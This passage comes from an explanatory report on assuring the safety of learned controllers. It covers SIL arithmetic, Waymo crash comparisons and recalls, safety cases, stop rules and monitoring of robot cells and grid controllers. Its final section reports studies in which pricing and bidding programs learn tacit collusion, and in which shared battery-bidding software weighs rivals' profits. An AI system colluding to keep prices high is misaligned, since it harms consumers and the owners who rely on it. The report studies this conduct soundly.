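(10⁻⁶)² × 8,760 ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

But some faults, such as an overheated cabinet, disable both channels at once. If 5% of failures are of this kind, they add 5 × 10⁻⁸, for a total of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which meets SIL 3. Running a thousand units for about four months could confirm the failure rate of a single channel. The rest of the evidence comes from the design itself, and its weakest part is the 5% figure, which is usually an engineer's estimate. If the true share is 10%, the design does not meet SIL 3.

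Software has no comparable failure rate, so IEC 61508 sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and check it, with stricter methods at higher integrity levels. For example, they might have to trace every requirement to the code that meets it and test every branch. A learned controller has no line of code that corresponds to "do not hit people", so designers usually keep it out of the safety function and apply the integrity level to the runtime monitor and the stop circuit. This works for a robot arm behind a laser scanner, but not for a car that needs a learned model to recognise pedestrians.

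### Why grid operators simulate

An operator would need 60 years without a blackout like the Iberian one to show from experience alone that a new controller would cause fewer than one every 20 years. The grid would have changed almost completely by then, and operators cannot black out a country to test a controller.

Grid operators therefore rely on simulation, which can also cover far more cases. Shamseldein tested a learned frequency controller on a model grid with 233 lines. That grid can lose one line in 233 ways, two in 27,028 ways and three in about two million ways. A computer can simulate every loss of one or two lines, while tests on live equipment could cover only a handful of cases.

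The rule of three applies to simulations too. If a controller survives 3,000 randomly chosen disturbances, it probably fails in fewer than one in 1,000 disturbances of that kind. Shamseldein's main comparison had 22 runs. Even if they were a random sample and the controller had passed them all, it could still fail in up to 13% of such runs.

These figures describe the simulated grid, and the real one may behave differently. Engineers can narrow the gap by connecting the actual controller to a simulator that imitates the grid in real time, which exposes faults in the controller's wiring, timing and software. They can also run the controller alongside the live grid with its commands disconnected and compare its proposals with what operators did. This second test uses real data, but can't show how the grid would have responded to the controller's commands.

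### Crash rates on the road

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles for useful crash studies. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. The IIHS is a research body that American insurers fund. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 crashes that a person might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75% fewer).

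The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to tell the federal regulator about almost any contact, while more than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. The researchers therefore read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it by discussion. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable.

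The result depends heavily on this judgement. Waymo's cars had 372 crashes in the sample with nobody at the wheel. If all of them were reportable, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The researchers judged only 17% to be reportable, and Waymo's rate would match the human rate if about 203 of the 372, or 55%, were.

The federal records also note whether police were involved, which allows a rough check. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers had judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. If the same shares held for Waymo, about 83 of its crashes would have involved police, instead of 64, and the reduction would be 59%. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but misjudged reports are unlikely to account for all of it.

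Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Over half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, so the mix of cities could have distorted the overall comparison. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes little, and the overall reduction is still 67%.

The sample is too small to show reliably how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on the rarer types of crash. The cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Their rate of crashes with cyclists, based on three crashes, could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. They had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

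Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo used a similar method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. The study increases the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

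These choices make a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it to only about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, where driving is easier than in central San Francisco. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its human baseline and 47% below the uncorrected 1.27. Waymo's baseline probably better matches the streets its cars use, but the 90% figure depends on that choice of baseline.

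### Disputes about the comparison

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's miles are mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, so comparing them with ordinary driving is unfair. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human figures, but not fast city roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones. Researchers can't correct for this because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit in a usable form.

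Many of Waymo's cars also travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect in the more serious driverless crashes of several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but it does not remove the bias from the injury figures.

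Jang also found reasons to distrust some of the federal data. The records include 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the automated car is usually the one hit. Companies tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, so a tow is weak evidence of how bad the crash was.

Another problem is that the companies write the crash accounts. Damage records showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but when Jang had a language model classify the accounts, it classified only seven of those crashes that way. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of account to decide which vehicle had struck which, so their finding that Waymo's cars rarely hit other vehicles deserves more caution than their overall crash rate.

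The car's software also keeps changing. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since an update could make a safe car dangerous. Waymo pools the miles driven by different versions because separating them would leave too few for a firm result. Both have a point, but anyone who applies the pooled figures to a new version is assuming that the update did not make the car less safe.

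The evidence does not yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fatal crashes more or less often than human drivers. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that Waymo had one fatal crash about every 64 million miles, based on two crashes in the 127 million miles it had driven at the time. That is worse than the American average of about one death every 80 million miles. But with only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere between one in 18 million miles and one in 525 million. The comparison also counts every fatal crash that involved a Waymo car, while the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes at a rate equivalent to about 2.8 over 127 million miles. Koopman expects a clear answer after about 2 billion miles.

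IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not have to publish their mileage, so it is impossible to know how common their crashes are. Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that does not end in a crash, such as Waymo's cars entering freeway construction zones.

Even a perfect comparison with human drivers would not settle how safe a car should be. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily safe.

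### The collision in Santa Monica

A crash in January 2026 shows how much the judgement of a self-driving car's safety depends on which human driver it is compared with. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road in front of the Waymo, which braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

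Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car had slowed to under 6 miles an hour by the time it reached her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour, with more than five times the energy. Waymo says this difference demonstrates its safety benefit.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the model tests only how a driver reacts once the child is visible, whereas a careful driver would already have slowed down outside a school at drop-off time. Koopman also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car used appropriate caution, and mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked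 vehicles nearby.

Waymo's own figures support this objection. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Here it fell by at least

17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car that began braking at the same point from below 15.9 miles an hour would have stopped before reaching her. The Waymo car would probably not have hit her at 15 miles an hour, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier. A person with the modelled reaction time would have had to drive even more slowly to avoid her. So Waymo may be right that its car reacted faster than a human would have, and Koopman may also be right that the car was going too fast for the situation.

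### Building a safety case

Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether a new release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Crash rates describe cars already on the road, and Waymo says they are not meant to establish whether a new release is safe enough. It uses them later to check whether its earlier judgement was sound.

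A safety case begins with a claim that is narrow enough to test. For a hypothetical factory cell, the claim might be that a robot arm can pack boxes of up to 10 kilograms, at up to 1 metre a second, without seriously injuring the trained workers who enter to clear jams. The claim is then divided into smaller claims that together would make it true. Each smaller claim needs evidence and should be presented with the best reason to doubt it.

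| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before a person can reach it. | The scanner triggers a stop at 1.20 metres, and the required distance is 1.09. None of 300 measured stops was too long. | The brakes will wear. | Staff measure a stop every month, and the cell locks if it is too long. |
| The stop function fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. | The failure rates of its two channels and the calculation for SIL 3. | One fault could disable both channels. | The channels have separate cabinets and power supplies, and losing power applies the brakes. |
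| The arm can't restart with someone inside. | A worker has to press a reset button outside the cell. | Someone kneeling behind a pallet is out of sight. | A floor-level scanner blocks the reset. |
| The learned gripping software can't cause a dangerous movement. | A separate safety controller limits speed and position. | The arm could throw a badly gripped box. | A screen surrounds the packing area, and the arm slows if its grip weakens. |

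The table shows why the pieces of evidence have to support one another. By themselves, 300 good stops are consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 100, which would be far too high. The claim is believable because the brake design is well understood, the scanner adds 11 centimetres of margin, and someone keeps measuring.

If temporary workers also enter the cell and nobody knows whether they have had the training, the doubt has no good answer, and the builder has to change the design or narrow the claim to exclude them. A safety case for a grid controller would have the same structure, but most of its evidence would come from simulation. The hardest doubt to resolve would be whether the simulation matches the installed equipment.

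### What the standards contribute

IEC 61508 defines the safety integrity levels (SILs) and the methods for reaching them, and industry-specific standards build on it. For a robot cell, engineers would use IEC 61508 or a machinery standard derived from it, along with ISO 10218, which covers robot hazards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 says little about learned software beyond advising against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

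ISO 26262 adapts this approach to faults in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The ratings produce a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Many ratings are higher for a driverless car because it has no driver who might correct a fault.

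A car can meet ISO 26262 and still hit someone while every part is working, for example when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO 21448 covers such cases. It requires the developer to search for unknown dangerous scenarios and then show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Investigators of the Santa Monica crash have so far reported no broken part, so whether the car should have slowed down near a school is a question for ISO 21448.

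ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI inside road vehicles. It adds questions about data that older standards did not need to include, such as whether the training images show children partly hidden by parked cars, and whether engineers kept the test images separate from the training images. It also covers checking the model after release, because streets change.

Under UL 4600, developers bring this evidence together in a safety case for vehicles that drive without a human. Koopman led the drafting of the standard. It lists many things for developers to consider, such as remote staff and maintenance, and requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, so two developers could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

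None of these standards deals specifically with learned grid controllers. IEC 61508 is general enough to cover a safety function in a power station or substation, but applying it would not show whether 10,000 inverters will remain stable together.

### The danger of arguing one side

Leveson, who helped develop STPA, has argued that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. An engineer who must complete the argument before a launch date has good reason to stop searching once the argument looks convincing. Leveson would rather the engineer try to show that the system is unsafe.

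In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, even though it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been badly done and had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The Nimrod had been flying for over 30 years, which gave the same kind of reassurance as a long accident-free record.

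Defenders of safety cases reply that the problem is how people write and review them. A developer who only fills in a checklist can be just as complacent, and a checklist doesn't show the reasoning. In a written argument, an assessor can see, for example, that a claim about worn brakes rests on tests of new ones. Some engineers now include doubts as a formal part of the case, as in the last two columns of the table. They consider a claim supported only after someone has answered each doubt or openly accepted it as a remaining risk.

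This reply is reasonable, but it works only if the people raising doubts want to find them. An assessor who depends on the developer for the next contract may be reluctant to delay a release. It helps to give the job to people who did not design the system, and to let them see the raw test results as well as the summary. The developer should also write down before release which results would overturn the claim. In the packing cell, a single monthly stop that is too long locks the arm until an engineer finds the cause, so a manager with orders to fill can't dismiss it as a bad reading.

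## Monitoring, fixing and stopping a system in service

A safety case describes a controller and its surroundings at the time of approval. Afterwards, brakes wear, road crews close lanes, new solar farms change how the grid responds, and engineers update the software. Someone has to notice when the old evidence no longer applies and decide whether the controller may keep running while engineers investigate. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 shows how hard this is. The company found a problem, fixed it, returned to the freeways and then had to leave them again.

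### Construction zones on the freeway

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more cars made the same mistake on 19 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it detects and responds to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

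Waymo said the errors may have occurred because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. In the second case, a car might recognise a row of cones but still cross it to avoid a swerving lorry. The new software addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began releasing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. A software recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and does not necessarily take a car off the road.

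More cars entered closed lanes that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more, apparently on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving takes effect |
| 17 November | Waymo's pause on freeway driving across the country becomes public |
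| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, which it announces the next day |

The counts for October and November come from the second recall's documents, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Other accounts differ on some details. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* places the Burlingame entries on separate occasions, but the documents list three incidents on one day. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes three cars entering a single closure that week. Rivers puts the police incident a day later. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, dates the national pause to Wednesday 18 November, but Aguilar Prieto (2026) had reported it the day before in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

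The sources also differ on when the cars returned to freeways in the summer. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, gives late July and early August, a month after the date in Waymo's filing. The filing gives the start of a gradual return, so passengers may have had to wait longer.

California's motor vehicle department called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. As an interim remedy, Waymo is keeping them all off freeways while it works on a permanent one.

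The police incident was a different kind of failure. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from an accident or debris. Most drivers realize they should stay behind it, even if they have never seen a traffic break before. Hogan expects driverless cars to learn such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". That is tolerable when the first encounter is likely to be harmless, but on a freeway where people are working, the first mistake could kill someone.

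### Noticing trouble before anyone is hurt

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the second recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A company therefore has to track leading indicators as well as crashes. These are measurements that get worse before anyone is hurt, such as how often its cars enter closed lanes.

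These events can be hard to count. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone can't record that it has entered one, so the company has to compare the car's route with road agencies' lists of closures, police reports and passengers' complaints. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses came from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, someone had to witness an incident for it to be reported.

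A larger fleet also makes the same fault more dangerous. When NHTSA opened its first investigation of the school-bus problem in October 2025, it had a press report of one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency inferred that earlier incidents were likely. At that mileage, a once-in-a-million-miles error happens about twice a week. If Waymo expands from 4,000 cars to 20,000 and the error rate per mile stays the same, that error will happen about five times as often. Engineers need the rate per mile to tell whether the software is improving, but the number of events per month better indicates the danger on the streets.

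### An update that broke older behaviour

The school-bus failures began with an August 2025 software update that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. A long-standing feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

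NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's chronology of a software fault and its repair. The faulty software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October engineers traced the cause while studying a rise in such cases. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

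Regression tests exist to catch this kind of fault. After each change, engineers rerun situations that the software used to handle correctly. Here the test would need a stopped bus with its signals on and traffic waiting behind it. It would also need to require that the car stay still until the signals go off, because the faulty version would have passed a test that checked only for collisions.

A staged update, which goes to a few vehicles first, would probably have missed the fault. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove some 14 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave, or 1.2 million miles per citation. If 1% of the fleet had received the new software first, those vehicles would have driven 20,000 miles a week and taken about 60 weeks to receive one citation. Staging works well for common faults, but to find rare ones engineers have to test the situations that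 trigger them, for example by sending the first updated cars, with safety drivers, along school-bus routes.

Each incident should also lead to new regression tests. On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another concerning how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car followed the directions of an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. A good test would repeat the scene with vans, pedestrians and rain obscuring the officer, and check that the car retains the last instruction. Engineers should keep some of the variations secret from the developers, who might otherwise fix only the cases they can see.

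A fix can also cause the opposite mistake. Waymo's June software gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, so its tests should have included a stray cone in an open lane, where braking hard could cause a rear-end crash.

### The request to stand down

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours. Waymo refused, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025) reports a slightly weaker claim from the company, that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

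The violations continued. By early January the district had counted 20 since the start of the school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The remote agent's mistake described earlier led to another violation on 12 January, and an incident with a bus on a special-needs route followed two days later. The NTSB is still investigating all the Austin cases.

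Koopman criticizes Waymo for continuing to drive after it had apparently tried two fixes and both had failed. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Koopman would like companies to decide in advance when they will suspend service, and suggests that states give driverless fleets penalty points, as they do human drivers.

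A reader replied to Koopman that if the cars prevent many deaths overall, a few rare weaknesses may be worth accepting. This is a good argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, but the district had asked only for a pause during part of the school day. The extra risk from passengers travelling with human drivers in those hours would have been small.

The January case with the remote agent also shows why a pause can protect people when a fix does not. The fix addressed a software fault, but this violation followed a person's mistake. It happened at 7:55 on a Monday morning, so a pause during bus hours would have kept the car away.

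On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The fix was therefore incomplete, though it may have helped. For example, if there had been 12 violations in the eight weeks before the fix and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. The real total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

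Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the violation.

### A stop rule

A stop rule sets, before release, how many events of a given kind will take the system out of service. The number is easier to agree on at that stage because, once the system is earning money, there is usually some reason to treat the latest event as an exception.

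Suppose a company decides that it can tolerate one closed-lane entry a month on average. If the entries are independent, the chance of exactly k of them in a month follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

Here m is the average number a month. With m = 1, the chance of four or more is

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019

A system that meets the target would have four or more entries in only about 2% of months. A month with four entries is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, so the company stops the system.

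| True average per month | Chance of four or more in a month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 6 | 85% |

The rule is slow to catch moderate problems. It would fail to stop a system three times worse than the target in about two months out of three. A system that meets the target would still have a 2% chance of being stopped each month, or about 20% over a year. A company that applied the rule to 20 kinds of event would have roughly a one-in-three chance of a needless stop each month, so it might respond to some of them with a restriction or an urgent review instead.

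If any 30 consecutive days count as a month, the rule would have taken Waymo off freeways by 6 November at the latest. There were eight incidents in the 37 days from 1 October, so either more than three fell in the first 30 days or at least five fell in the last seven, and either would have triggered the rule. The stop would have come before the three entries on 9 November, provided Waymo knew about the earlier incidents in time. In April and May the rule would have made little difference, because Waymo voluntarily restricted freeway driving within about a day of each cluster.

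The calculation is weaker for those clusters because the five entries on one day in Phoenix and the seven on one day in the Bay Area were probably not independent. All the cars ran similar software, so if one car wrongly entered a closure, the next could too. A company might therefore count closures instead of cars when it estimates how often the software fails. It also needs a faster rule that routes the rest of the fleet around a closure after the first confirmed entry.

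### When one event is too many

The rule of four doesn't account for how bad each event could have been, so a car that rolls into an empty closed lane at walking pace counts the same as one that passes a road crew at 60 miles an hour. If a company waits for the fourth event before it acts, someone may be killed first.

One remedy is to work out the limit from the harm the company would tolerate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would tolerate no more than one death in 100 years from closed-lane entries, and that one entry in 200 would kill someone. It could tolerate 200 entries in 1,200 months, or one every six months. At that rate (m = 1/6 per month), the chance of two or more entries in a month is about 1.2%, so the company should stop at the second.

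The same reasoning gives a limit of one for the worst events, such as a robot arm moving while somebody is inside its cell or a car driving over a person. If the tolerable rate is below about once in four years, the chance of seeing even one in a given month is less than 2%. Nobody can measure the figure of one in 200 without the deaths that the rule is supposed to prevent, so engineers have to estimate it from speeds and distances in near misses, and should err on the cautious side.

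### Going back into service

The company also needs a rule for restarting. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the June software. Its cars had been under freeway restrictions since May, so it must have had little ordinary driverless experience with the fix on freeways and relied largely on other evidence, such as simulation or supervised tests.

By the rule of three, a company needs three months without a car entering a closure to be 95% confident that the average is below one entry a month. Deliberate tests are quicker. If the cars pass 300 varied closures with safety drivers aboard and never enter one, the failure rate is probably below 1% per closure. But if the fleet meets 100 closures a month, that could still mean up to about one entry a month. The company should therefore return only a few cars to service at first, starting on freeways with no planned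 work. It can add difficult routes as the record grows.

### Updating and retraining a grid controller

A grid controller may produce too many warnings to count one by one. The safety checks on Shamseldein's simulated frequency controller replaced 0.78% of its commands in the main test. At that rate, they would replace about 6,700 a day in normal operation. Successive commands resemble one another, so the Poisson rule does not apply. Operators might instead investigate if replacements exceed 2% of commands over an hour, and return to conventional control at 10%. They would set those thresholds from trials with the controller's commands disconnected.

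The grid can also change while the controller stays the same. At the 400-kilovolt substation in the earlier examples, a new line might mean that shifting the voltage by one kilovolt takes 80 megavars of reactive power instead of 50. Every correction would then be too small. Comparing the predicted and measured voltages after each command would reveal this within days, long before the voltage left its permitted range.

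Stopping a grid controller means handing its work to another one. A conventional controller has to be ready, with settings that match the current grid, and staff should switch to it regularly to check that it works. An operator should install an update in one area first, when demand is moderate and engineers are on duty, and keep the old version ready to reinstall. If 10,000 inverters install the same faulty update overnight, they may all fail the next time the voltage rises. Spreading the update over several weeks limits the damage, but the old and new versions then have to work together, so the operator should simulate that combination beforehand.

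A controller that keeps learning in service is harder to manage because its behaviour changes a little every day, without a release date or new tests. After six months it may behave quite differently from the controller that the original evidence covered. It is safer to freeze the version in service, train a copy on the new data, and treat the copy as an update that has to pass every regression test. The training data should mark the periods when the fallback was in control, or training may attribute the fallback's decisions to the controller.

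A frozen controller performs somewhat worse because it adapts more slowly. An operator who needs faster adaptation could let the controller adjust a few settings within tested limits.

### Wear and updates in a robot cell

The most useful leading indicator in a robot cell may be a stopwatch reading. In the packing cell described earlier, the scanner leaves a margin of 0.11 metres beyond the required distance. Each extra second of stopping time would add 1.6 metres for the person's walking and 0.5 for the arm's own movement, 2.1 metres in all. The margin therefore allows for

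0.11 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 0.05 seconds

of extra stopping time. If the monthly test shows the arm taking 0.01 seconds longer each time, the margin will last about five months. Staff can replace the brakes in the third month, instead of waiting for a failed test to lock the cell.

Factories should also record how often people enter a robot's cell to clear jams. An update to the learned gripping software could double the number of dropped boxes without changing the safety controller, and workers would then have to enter the cell twice as often. Such an update needs a trial on one cell, with jams counted before and after. If the update lets the arm carry heavier boxes or move faster, engineers have to measure the stopping distance and contact forces again.

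Stopping a robot cell is less disruptive than stopping a grid controller, and a paused arm is unlikely to endanger anyone. The main drawback is lost production, so if stops become frequent, the supervisor should find out why before someone covers the sensor to keep production going.

A single factory may never see the rarest faults. If each robot has a certain fault about once in 50 years of operation, a factory with five robots will see it about once a decade and may dismiss it as bad luck. A supplier with 5,000 of these robots in use could learn of about 100 cases a year, but only if its customers report them. Purchase contracts could require factories to report every unexpected movement and suppliers to warn all their customers when the reports form a pattern.

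## Checking whether machine-run infrastructure comes to suit the machines

A company can watch each of its controllers closely and still miss a slow change across all of them. Some writers fear that, as software takes over more decisions, grids, roads and factories will come to suit the software better than the people who depend on them. The mildest version of this claim is that people rebuild their surroundings so that machines can work in them. Another is that machines favour other machines, for example by keeping prices high together or preferring text that a machine wrote. The most far-reaching version, that competition gradually pulls whole systems away from human needs, requires its own evidence, because even good evidence for the mildest version does little to support it.

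### Surroundings rebuilt for machines

People have adapted their surroundings to machines. Factories fenced off early robots because the arms could not detect anyone nearby. The fences let owners run the arms at full speed and made workers safer, but they took up some floor space. After the forklift death in Washington State, the investigators recommended that workers do most of the adapting.

The 2023 edition of the US federal manual on road signs and markings added a part on automated vehicles. It advises road agencies on markings that cameras can read more easily, such as wider lane lines. These also help human drivers, especially at night, so the main downside is the cost to taxpayers.

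Data centres have changed more. Cruzes (2026) explains in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that older sites were designed for moderate, fairly steady heat. Air alone can't cool a rack of AI chips that draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts, so builders install liquid cooling. The type of cooling affects how much water the site uses, and a local water permit can limit how much computing it does. Cruzes concentrates on what operators need, but their neighbours rely on the same water and grid capacity.

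Changes to grid rules can suit data centres or the grid's other customers. NERC's advice to consider data centres when setting reconnection delays would adapt the grid to them. In the earlier example, the longer sequence would keep the data centres connected, but other customers might wait 48 seconds longer for power. A rule on how large a voltage dip data centres must withstand would instead require their owners to pay for sturdier equipment, making the grid steadier for everyone else.

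People chose each of these changes and could reverse most of them, so the examples don't amount to a drift towards infrastructure that suits the machines. But some changes are much harder to reverse than others. Lane lines wear off within a few years, while a warehouse with aisles too narrow for people would need rebuilding.

### Bidding software that keeps prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reported in 2020 that pricing programs consistently learned, by trial and error, to charge more than competitive prices. The programs did this without communicating or being told to collude, which economists call tacit collusion.

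The threat of retaliation can keep bids high. Suppose two power stations each earn €2,000 an hour while both bid high. If one undercuts the other, it earns €3,000 for an hour, but its rival then bids low for five hours and each earns €500 an hour. Over the six hours, the station that undercut makes €5,500 instead of €12,000. A bidding program that remembers past rounds and values future profit can learn not to undercut.

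Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for this behaviour in a simulated market with four generators. After each round, each generator's program observed its own output and profit and the prices across the network, but not its rivals' bids. The researchers trained the programs for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings, which differed in demand, costs and whether power lines had limits. They then ran three tests on the three settings they considered most informative:

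- They forced one generator to undercut the others, to see whether the others would punish it with lower bids and later relent.
- They retrained the programs with little memory and almost no weight on future profit.
- They let each generator in turn choose its most profitable immediate bid, to see whether profits would rise at first and then fall below their earlier level.

Two settings gave results consistent with collusion on all three tests. In the third, prices were high because transmission line limits left some generators with little competition. These limits probably explain part of the high prices in the other two settings as well, since removing memory there ended the punishment but did not consistently lower the bids.

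The experiment shows that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often it would. Demand and costs never changed in it, and the training method used market-wide information that real competitors would not normally share. *Tacit algorithmic collusion in deep reinforcement learning guided price competition* (2024), which simulated competing electric-car charging hubs, found low to moderate collusion, depending on the hubs' learning method.

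Stronger evidence comes from real batteries on the Australian grid. Their owners set broad goals, such as how much risk to take, and bidding software from an outside supplier calculates and submits the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose supplier is known. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, asked whether a battery's bids serve only its owner or also serve rival owners who use the same software. The test treats each battery as if it were maximising

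own profit + λ × profit of rivals' batteries on the same software

λ is the weight that a battery's bidding gives to its rivals' profits, where 0 means no weight and 1 means as much as its owner's profits. Suppose that offering more power would earn the owner another $200 but lower the market price, costing the rivals $300. The battery would offer the power if λ were 0 but withhold it if λ were 1.

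Eschenbaum recalculated the market's results with altered bids and found that batteries held back in the evening peak, with λ close to 1. This happened only when one supplier's software ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups from batteries on different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

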